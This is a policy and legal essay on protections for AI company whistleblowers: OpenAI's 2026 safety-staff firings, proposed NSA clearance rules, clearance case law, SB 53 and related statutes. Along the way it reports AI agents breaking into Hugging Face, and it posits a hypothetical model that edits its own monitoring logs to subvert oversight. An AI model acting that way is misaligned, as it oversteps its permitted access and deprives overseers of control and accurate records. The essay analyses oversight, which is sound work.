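In June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They asked the companies to accept four principles:

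- They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested financial benefits.
- They would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

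Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called the company reckless but offered few details. The complaint was fair, since readers couldn't judge how serious the problems were. But the signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from being specific, so they couldn't easily give details in a letter asking for permission to do so. The current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously, which suggests they thought even a letter that revealed no secrets was risky.

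If OpenAI did what Altman described, it met most of the first request. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This verification gives outsiders a better view of a company, but it does not by itself give worried employees someone to report concerns to.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would have to tolerate some leaks it considered unjustified. An employee might also misjudge when the other routes had failed. OpenAI's 2026 dispute with three of its safety staff concerned the related question of how freely employees could talk to outside safety researchers.

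### The executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to release AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, citing the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

The timing gives some reason for suspicion, since she opposed a product and lost her job before its release. But executives disagree about products all the time, so almost any executive's dismissal will follow some disagreement. To judge this case, an outsider would need to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and how the company had handled similar complaints about people who supported the launch.

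OpenAI has a decent reason not to publish those facts, because they would expose the colleague as well as the executive. This secrecy protects an honest complainant, but it would also protect a company that had invented or exaggerated a complaint. Too little evidence is public to fairly call this either discipline or retaliation.

News of the executive's dismissal came out in the same week that an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's plan for advertising in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, the researcher explained her fears of "manipulating users". She gave up her job but could choose when to leave and what reason to give, while the executive had to answer an accusation.

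### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face that summer. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager.

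OpenAI's first public explanation was that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (cited in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

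The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons in person. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied leaking any and called the firing "pretextual".

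Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove that access. Neither side has published enough to show whether she went on reading the executive's messages. Most employers would treat that as serious misconduct, but dismissal was very harsh if she had only kept access that nobody removed.

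On 8 October the three published a letter urging OpenAI's safety leadership to keep the company working with outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring its Astra model to *The Information*, which had reported on the subject on 1 September. They wrote that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

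OpenAI replied the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) and that it had acted "after a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

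A more specific accusation emerged later in October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) identified the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

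Redwood was one of the two organisations that OpenAI had let examine the Hugging Face incident, so contact with its staff was not strange. But OpenAI opened its records to them for only six days, and permission to discuss the incident did not extend to model designs. The deleted messages give OpenAI a reason for suspicion, though many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. The deletion also deprives the researchers of the best evidence that they had done nothing wrong.

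The two sides may disagree more about what the rules allowed than about what happened. In their letter, the three said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. So he did share materials, but OpenAI may have thought he removed too little, or that someone else should have decided what was sensitive. An honest employee can break such a rule unknowingly, particularly when the job involves talking to outsiders.

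### Lost access and rumour

Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Losing access this way makes it harder for dismissed employees to defend themselves, because messages that might show what a manager approved are usually on the company's systems. It also meant Korbak could no longer follow OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in.

Rumours can do further damage. Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors" intended to discredit the three, who responded in their letter to "various versions of events circulating" among staff. The company may not have started any of these stories. When it says only that someone broke a rule, colleagues guess at the rest, as Morrison and Milliken's theory of organisational silence would predict. Future employers may hear the guesses too, and the researcher may never get a chance to answer them.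 Accusations followed Cold War scientists from one post to the next in a similar way, although there is no evidence that other AI companies have refused to hire the three.

### A practical test for pretext

Four questions help distinguish discipline from retaliation when an employer and a former employee give incompatible accounts. They do not replace the legal burden of proof, which varies between laws.

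The date when managers began looking for a breach matters more than the date of the dismissal. A company has a much better defence if it opened its investigation before the employee dissented than if it opened it the week after.

Next, did the employer give written reasons at the time, naming the rule, the act and roughly when it happened? A written reason is harder to change once new facts come out. Many employers avoid giving one because a lawyer may later quote it against them, so its absence is a bad sign but fairly common.

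The employer should also give the employee, the remaining staff and the public compatible explanations for a dismissal, and should not switch reasons when the first is challenged.

The most informative question, as in the example of Ines's copied files, is what happened to people who broke the same rule without dissenting.

Applied to the October dismissals, the test gives this result:

| Question | Known publicly | Still missing |
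|---|---|---|
| Timing | The firings came about a month after METR's report and the article on Astra | When the investigation began, and why |
| Written reasons | Korbak said he received none; OpenAI issued short general statements | The rule, act and date for each person |
| Consistency | OpenAI kept to "sensitive information" in public; the three describe different spoken reasons | OpenAI's own records of the three decisions |
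| Comparable cases | OpenAI fired two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024 | How it treated other staff who broke the same rules |

The timing fits both accounts. A company will look for the source when a newspaper publishes its secrets, and if it resents its critics, it may use that search to get rid of them.

OpenAI has been more consistent than its critics acknowledge. On 1 October it said that the three had broken protocols for sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026), and it was still giving that general explanation eight days later. The three could also have broken the same policy in different ways. OpenAI's consistency is harder to defend on METR. Forlini reports that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR, but Korbak says such communication was the only reason it gave him.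 In NPR's paraphrase, OpenAI said the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was at least part of the complaint.

OpenAI's 2024 firings are an imperfect comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future highly capable AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner says he had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign and had written a memo criticising the company's security. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi warned that this was only one side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week.

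These cases could show that OpenAI consistently punishes leaks, or that it tends to find leaks among people who have annoyed its leaders. Telling the two apart requires knowing how it treated employees who did the same things but were not critics. Suppose an audit found that 40 employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers, that 10 of them worked on safety, and that the company had fired three, all from safety. If it had chosen three of the 40 at random, the chance that all three worked on safety would be about 1.2%. There might still be an innocent explanation, such as the three having sent more sensitive material, but the company would need to provide it.

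On the public evidence, the October dismissals could have been discipline, retaliation or a mixture. The strongest point against OpenAI is its failure to be specific with the people it dismissed. Privacy is a weak excuse, because Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three with any specific concerns, which it could do without publishing any model designs. In OpenAI's favour, the most important point is that the alleged breaches, if they happened, were serious enough that many companies with no grievance against safety researchers would have dismissed people for them.

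The main inquiry into the firings is a letter that twenty House Democrats, including Representative Greg Casar, sent to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November. The answers would fill several gaps in the table, but a letter from members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, cannot force a company to respond.

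California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the firings, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither inquiry was about the dismissals. No lawsuit by the three had become public by early December 2026. The lack of a known lawsuit is weak evidence about who is right, because lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the law may not protect conversations with private safety groups even if OpenAI fired the three for having them. Any settlement could also be confidential.

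### Whether AI company staff have fallen silent

AI company staff spoke out in the months before the firings. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, over a thousand employees of top AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, so that safety work could catch up. They used the term "pacing", which Wang had coined. The Next Web reported that Senator Bernie Sanders later cited a petition signed by more than 1,100 AI company employees, apparently the same letter. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, partly because of the break-in, and issued dire warnings that lawmakers noticed.

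Both events came before the October dismissals, so they cannot show whether those dismissals frightened anyone. The three say colleagues are now afraid to speak, but that is also weak evidence by itself. Although they know many of the people concerned, they have an obvious interest in the claim, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it to a reporter.

A better test would follow the method economists used to study self-censorship in their own profession. Researchers could anonymously survey safety staff at OpenAI and another AI company about the concerns they withheld before and after October. A larger rise in withheld concerns at OpenAI than at the other company would support the claim of a chilling effect.

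Even a thousand signatures are weak evidence of whether one engineer would report one problem. A company cannot easily fire hundreds of signatories, and most of them face little individual risk. Suppose Ines has 100 points to lose and puts her chance of retaliation for signing at 0.1%. Her expected loss is 0.1 points, so she would sign even if she thought her name had only a 0.2% chance of producing a result worth 100 points to her. By comparison, the expected loss from warning the head of safety about the edited monitoring logs was 30 points.

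The petition and Ines's warning also differ in content. The July signatories could argue for a slowdown using what newspapers had already reported. Ines can't warn about the logs without revealing what happened in six particular runs. Few people know about those runs, so the company could probably work out who had talked. She also has to say that her manager's explanation may be wrong. People who sign a petition about the whole industry don't have to do that, and some executives of top AI companies have themselves called for ways to avert disaster.

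The Anthropic researcher's resignation falls between the two. The researcher spoke by name and without the protection of a group, but resigning removed the threat of dismissal. An employee who wants to stay and fix the problem still faces that threat.

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Nothing in the letter suggests that OpenAI punished either employee.

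## Security vetting of AI company staff

An AI company that dismisses a researcher cannot stop a competitor from hiring them, but the government could if the work required a security clearance. Most AI research needs no clearance today. Research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, may come to require one because AI models have become good at finding weaknesses in it.

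### The National Security Agency's proposals

On 6 December 2026 Reuters reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, was considering rules for cryptography research at AI companies. Its two anonymous sources described three proposals, according to the version Geo News carried, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). People in the AI industry would need a government clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI-assisted code-breaking. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find flaws in cryptographic algorithms.

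The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. A pause affects everyone who does the work, whereas a clearance rule would let officials decide person by person who could do it.

The NSA has shared its proposed rules with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Oreskovic (2026), in *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research*, asks whether the NSA, which the industry does not much trust, or a more traditional regulator would enforce them. An agency that granted staff their clearances, heard their appeals and saw the findings first would face very few checks.

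OpenAI's Sam Altman has said the government is right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Officials often require private employees who do sensitive government work to hold clearances, but have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

### What a clearance rule would add to an employer's power

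Suppose Ines, the invented AI engineer, joins a team that tests encryption. She counts dismissal as a loss of only 100 points, because a competitor would probably hire her. Losing her clearance would bar her from the same work at every American company, so she might count it as a loss of 300. A 10% chance of losing her clearance would then deter her as much as a 30% chance of dismissal. The rule would put AI researchers in this one field in much the same position as Cold War weapons physicists.

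Under the first-look proposal, an employee who told a journalist about a finding the NSA had classified would risk prosecution as well as dismissal. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. AI companies employ many foreign experts, and would have to seek exemptions for them or keep key research for American staff.

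An employer's accusation could affect a security clearance decision. The 2017 federal guidelines list thirteen areas of concern, including foreign influence, debt, drug use and the mishandling of protected information, such as a company's proprietary information. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026 of mishandling sensitive information, but they dispute this. If they ever needed clearances, officials could weigh the accusation against them, though nothing suggests that this has happened.

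### Spies, false applicants and a hidden recorder

The case for vetting is strong, because foreign governments want AI companies' secrets and an employee may be the easiest way to get them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into the companies' response. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic wrote that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states or competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. A decent background check can expose a false identity, and later checks may reveal that someone is under pressure.

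On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, the files that make up a trained model. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who thought the case showed the need for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls can apply equally to everyone, so they give officials less opportunity to punish opinions than individual vetting does, but they also leave fewer people able to notice a danger.

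Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, propose risk-based vetting, which generally means checking people according to the risk they pose instead of excluding whole nationalities. They say this would protect national security while letting American labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers. This is better than banning foreign staff, but its fairness depends on what counts as a risk. It is reasonable to ask whether someone has a relative who works for a foreign intelligence service, but not whether they signed a petition to slow AI development.

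Companies' own monitoring creates a similar problem, even when no government clearance is involved. A system that flags private messages to outsiders would catch a spy, but also a safety researcher talking to an outside evaluator. A company employee then has to decide which of the two it has flagged.

### What the courts will review

Employees who lose a clearance have few rights in court. The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which concerned a man who lost his job at a naval facility after the navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the Supreme Court ruled that the board could not examine whether the denial was justified.

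The Court's first main reason was that the president controls access to national security information and nobody has a right to a clearance. The second was that a clearance decision predicts whether a person might reveal secrets, and outsiders lack the expertise to judge that. The Court took its test for granting a clearance from President Eisenhower's 1953 order. It accepted that the board could still check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the agency had followed its own procedures.

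Later judges built on that exception. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains how the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, separates a clearance decision from the methods used to reach it. In *Lee*, the D.C. Circuit refused to hear even a constitutional challenge to the reasons for revoking a person's clearance. In *Greenberg*, it agreed to consider whether questions put to employees violated their right against self-incrimination. In *Rattigan*, it allowed a discrimination claim on the theory that an FBI employee had knowingly given security officials false information.

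The *Rattigan* exception might help an AI researcher whose manager lied about them to officials, though the case concerned a government colleague rather than a company manager. It would be much harder to challenge a manager who reported a true but trivial breach.

The case of Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born physicist, shows how these limits affect a contractor's employee. He worked at a naval nuclear laboratory near Pittsburgh and had publicly criticised the FBI and American foreign policy. The Energy Department revoked his clearance in 2008 and cut off his administrative appeal on security grounds. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected his retaliation claim because it could not decide whether his speech was the real reason for the revocation without judging the department's security reasons.

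Courts still take this view. In April 2026 another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by a former Homeland Security employee, who said officials had stalled his clearance because he complained of disability discrimination (Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026)).

### Retaliation claims inside the government

Because courts mostly stay out of these disputes, employees rely on two rules that the government applies to itself. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19, issued in 2012, bars officials from using clearance decisions to punish people for protected disclosures, which are reports that meet the directive's conditions. Congress passed a similar ban in 2014, now codified at 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j).

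The statute protects lawful reports of illegality, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The report must go to an approved recipient, such as the head of the agency or an inspector general (an official who investigates wrongdoing inside the government). The statute would therefore protect a cleared engineer who reported a serious danger to an approved recipient, even if nobody had broken a law, but not one who told a journalist or an outside evaluator.

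Suppose Ines works for a contractor on a Defense Department project and warns an inspector general that a model is dangerous, and officials then move to revoke her clearance. She should normally get written reasons and a chance to reply. As a contractor's employee, she can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, where she can question witnesses. This system grew out of *Greene v. McElroy*, the 1959 case about unnamed accusers. Contractors' employees have stronger appeal rights here than many federal employees, whose final appeal may go to a panel chosen by the head of their agency.

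Ines's retaliation claim goes through a separate process. The agency reviews it first, usually with its inspector general. If she loses, she can petition the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, who may assemble a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend restoring her clearance, but the head of the agency decides.

She also faces a harder test than she would under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under both laws, her claim depends on whether her report was a contributing factor in the punishment, but a government agency that revokes her clearance only has to show that it would more likely than not have done so anyway. The reviewers must also give the "utmost deference" to the agency's view of the threat. A 60% chance that she would have been punished anyway would defeat her claim here, though not under Sarbanes-Oxley.

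Congress extended the statute to contractors' employees in 2018, but it doesn't fully protect them. If Ines's company takes her off the project before officials decide her case, she no longer needs a clearance, and the officials will normally close the case. The accusation stays in her file, and she never gets to answer it.

The NSA's proposals could create another gap. The statute covers employees of government contractors and grant recipients. An AI company that needed clearances for private research might be neither, so its staff might have to hold clearances without protection from retaliatory decisions. No court has considered the question, but Congress could settle it with one sentence in any law requiring the clearances.

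### When the president gives the order

These rules rely on a president or agency head to correct an official who abuses the system, but in 2025 President Trump ordered clearance revocations himself. His March order named Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and others, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). In August the administration announced it was revoking the clearances of another 37 current and former officials, Black Enterprise reported.

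Trump fired Chris Krebs, the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, in November 2020 after Krebs publicly rejected claims that the election had been rigged. On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held and to review his conduct in office. The order also suspended clearances at organisations associated with him, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne, pending a review. Krebs resigned from the company a week later.

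The measure against SentinelOne is the most worrying part of the precedent for AI staff. If an AI company needed security clearances for its research, a president could threaten all its employees' clearances because it employed one critic. The company would then have a strong commercial reason to get rid of the critic, and the government would never have to rule on that person's own clearance.

In 2019, the whistleblower lawyer Mark Zaid represented the intelligence official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" and suggested suing him for treason. The March 2025 order included Zaid, and agencies revoked his security clearance without individual review. The Director of National Intelligence later agreed in an interview that the revocations had been "fun". Zaid challenged his revocation in court.

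In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance while the case continued. Ali found that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the "sole reason" for the revocation, and that the revocation probably violated his freedom of speech. The government suggested that it might have been protecting classified information, but Ali did not find this credible because the revocation order cited only the "national interest" and never mentioned national security.

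Ali also found a probable due process violation, because the government had damaged both Zaid's career and, by publicly accusing him of dishonesty, his reputation. This part of the ruling might not apply to an agency that revoked a cryptographer's clearance without public comment, even if the cryptographer lost just as much work.

Zaid's clients suffered too. He could no longer see a whistleblower complaint he had helped one of them file. An AI researcher with a classified concern would need a lawyer with a clearance, and few lawyers may have one if representing whistleblowers puts it at risk.

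The ruling limits presidential power, but a careful administration could probably avoid those limits. Zaid won because officials skipped the usual process. If they had written an individual security assessment and still revoked his clearance, *Lee* might have kept the court from examining their reasons. The government said in January 2026 that it would obey the order while it appealed, but did not rule out revoking his clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*.

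On appeal, the government has argued that courts cannot review such revocations at all, even if the president targeted Catholics or Jews. "It is not reviewable," its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit on 14 May 2026 (Curriden, 2026, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Judges have also disagreed about how far to trust security claims against an AI company itself. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally blacklisted Anthropic, and wrote that national security was "not a blank check" for punishing critics (Ahmadi, 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*). The following month a divided D.C. Circuit panel held that security concerns justified excluding Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither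 ruling concerned an employee's clearance.

Directive 19 and section 3341(j) offered little help in these cases. Krebs had made his statements in public, and Zaid's legal work was not an employee's report to an approved recipient. Even a person with a valid claim would have had to take it to officials who serve under the president, and Trump had fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

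### Separating vetting from control of opinion

If AI staff must have clearances, three safeguards would make it harder to use them against dissenters.

The government should have to give written reasons that name the act and roughly when it happened, so that the person can respond. A 1995 executive order already promises most people an explanation as detailed as security allows. But Zaid's experience shows that a president can ignore that promise, so Congress should put it in a statute. When the reasons would reveal an informant or a secret method, the government could show them to a cleared lawyer acting for the employee, as long as it could not then revoke the lawyer's clearance.

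An appeal should go to someone whom neither the agency nor the company can dismiss, and whose decision is binding. The D.C. Circuit left room for this in *Lee*, where it found that judges had no workable standard "at least absent congressional action". Congress could ask the reviewer to decide only whether officials would have reached the same decision about an identical person who had not dissented. The reviewer would mostly compare files and would not have to predict who might become a spy. Officials could fairly object that wrongly restoring a clearance might expose a code-breaking method, which is worse than one person wrongly losing a job. Keeping the employee off secret work but on full pay until a fixed deadline would be a reasonable compromise.

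Congress should also forbid officials to use a person's views on AI safety as evidence in vetting. Officials should not consider whether someone belongs to a safety group, has called for slower development or lacks enthusiasm for a project. The board that judged Oppenheimer weighed his enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, and no current guideline explicitly rules out the same mistake. The ban should not cover plans to break the rules. Officials would have a legitimate reason to refuse access to an engineer who promises to publish the methods of a code-breaking programme, but not to one who only says the programme is reckless.

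An official who dislikes a critic could still evade the ban by citing an old debt or a foreign cousin. Refusal rates could reveal a pattern. Suppose officials refused 4% of all applicants from AI companies but 12% of those who had signed the July 2026 petition for slower development. That gap would justify an investigation, though the signatories might differ in other ways, such as having more relatives abroad. An independent auditor should compare the rates after the decisions are made, because the vetting office would need a list of signatories to do it, and it must not use that information.

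## Which AI safety warnings the law protects

Most AI company staff hold no security clearance, so whether they can safely report a danger depends on ordinary employment law and a few newer statutes written for AI. American law protects many reports that a company has broken a rule. It protects warnings about something dangerous but legal much less reliably, and it gives private-sector employees very little protection if they warn the public.

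A protected disclosure is a report that meets a law's conditions for protection against retaliation. The conditions cover who speaks, what the report is about, who receives it and what the speaker believes. Ines, the hypothetical engineer who found that a model had edited its own monitoring logs, has to meet all four. If she is a contractor and the law covers only employees, that law does not protect her, even if her report was accurate and went to the right official.

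Someone who will probably meet each condition may still be unlikely to meet all of them. If Ines's lawyer gives her an 80% chance of meeting each of the four, and the chances are independent, she has a 41% chance of meeting them all (0.8⁴). Even then, she would have to show that she was punished because of her report.

The belief requirement is usually the easiest to meet. Most of these laws require a reasonable belief, meaning one that a person with Ines's training and information could hold, even if it later proves wrong. A few provisions require only good faith, meaning that she was honest. An employee with a sincere but groundless fear meets only the good-faith standard.

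### Dangers that break no rule

The condition about content causes the most trouble. Ines's employer plans to let the model change its own training code on Monday. If no law forbids this, a statute that protects only reports of illegality does not protect her, however dangerous the plan is. Signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter made the same complaint about ordinary whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues apply it to the Hugging Face break-in of 2026. They write that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body.

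Some laws avoid the problem by also protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The phrase comes from the law that covers federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. A general fear that AI is advancing too fast would probably fail this test because it is not specific. Ines can name a model, a date and six test runs, but she would struggle to show that harm was likely, since her manager has an innocent explanation for the runs.

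### California's two levels of protection

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI had publicly passed the computing threshold by late January 2026. Others have probably passed it since.

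Before SB 53, California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke a law and who tells a government agency, a boss or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 made this law more useful by giving AI companies new legal duties. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must not make materially false statements about those risks. All developers covered by SB 53 must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Any employee, including a salesperson, can report a breach of these duties under section 1102.5.

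The second level protects warnings about danger even if nobody has broken a law, but only from a "covered employee". FindLaw's text of the statute defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which it does one of three things:

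- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some very serious harms. If a model's bad medical advice killed 200 people over a year, the deaths would fall outside the definition because they came from many incidents rather than one, and because giving bad advice is not on the list. LawAI points out that the definition also excludes a cyberattack directed by a human, whatever its scale.

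Ines has a better case than most people. She tests models, so she is probably a covered employee, and a model that interferes with its own monitoring may be evading control. The number of victims is harder to show, because she would need reasonable grounds to connect six edited log files to an incident that could hurt more than 50 people, and she may have little idea what the model would do with its new access.

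Ines might do better by arguing that the edits were a critical safety incident. The statute's definition includes cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. If the six runs qualify, the company has 15 days to report them, and after that any employee could report its failure to do so. But the company plans to give the model access on Monday, well before the deadline. Until the deadline passes, she has to rely on the provision for covered employees.

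Protection also depends on who receives the warning. According to FindLaw's text, a covered employee can take a warning to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a boss or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The emergency office that receives the companies' incident reports is not on the list, though employees can still report violations of law to it under section 1102.5.

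SB 53's remedies are good. The law puts the same heavy burden of proof on the company as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does. A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees in deciding. An appeal does not suspend the order. A dismissed safety researcher could therefore be back at work in weeks, while Trevor Murray's case against UBS ran for thirteen years. The statute also forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures, so an employee can object to a gag clause before anyone has been punished.

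An employee's lawsuit is the only serious financial threat to an employer that retaliates. The state can also fine the employer up to $10,000, but a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes.

### New York, trade secrets and Europe

New York's law is broader and older than SB 53. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, in its current form since January 2022, covers current and former employees and individual contractors in every industry. It protects a report to a supervisor or a public body if the person reasonably believes that the employer is breaking a law, or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that a danger of significant harm to one person can be enough. Employees must usually try to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with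 exceptions for cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

An employee who reports a danger may reveal a trade secret in doing so, and the company could sue. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from anyone they didn't tell.

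This immunity helps an employee who wants to show a regulator the evidence, but like other laws about illegality, it does not cover reports of danger alone. If Ines sent the logs to an official only because Monday's plan was dangerous, she would not be reporting a suspected violation. The immunity also covers only liability under trade secret law, so it would not stop the company from firing her.

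The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more people, including contractors, suppliers' staff, former employees, job applicants, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a whistleblower's report. LawAI thinks the omission of relatives from SB 53 matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Under the directive, a person who shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm does not have to prove that the report led to the harm, and the employer must prove that it had good grounds for its actions.

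The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in certain fields, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Under the timetable in the EU's AI Act, it has covered reports of breaches of that act since 2 August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores such a danger may be breaking the law, and an employee who reports it may be protected. This may not help Ines, because the act largely leaves out research and testing before a model reaches the market. An engineer dismissed in San Francisco probably could not rely on the directive.

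### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI, but existing statutes partly protect some AI staff. Employees of listed companies may be able to use Sarbanes-Oxley if they report fraud against shareholders or a breach of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Congress has often filled such gaps one industry at a time, a practice that Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces to a 1978 law for nuclear workers.

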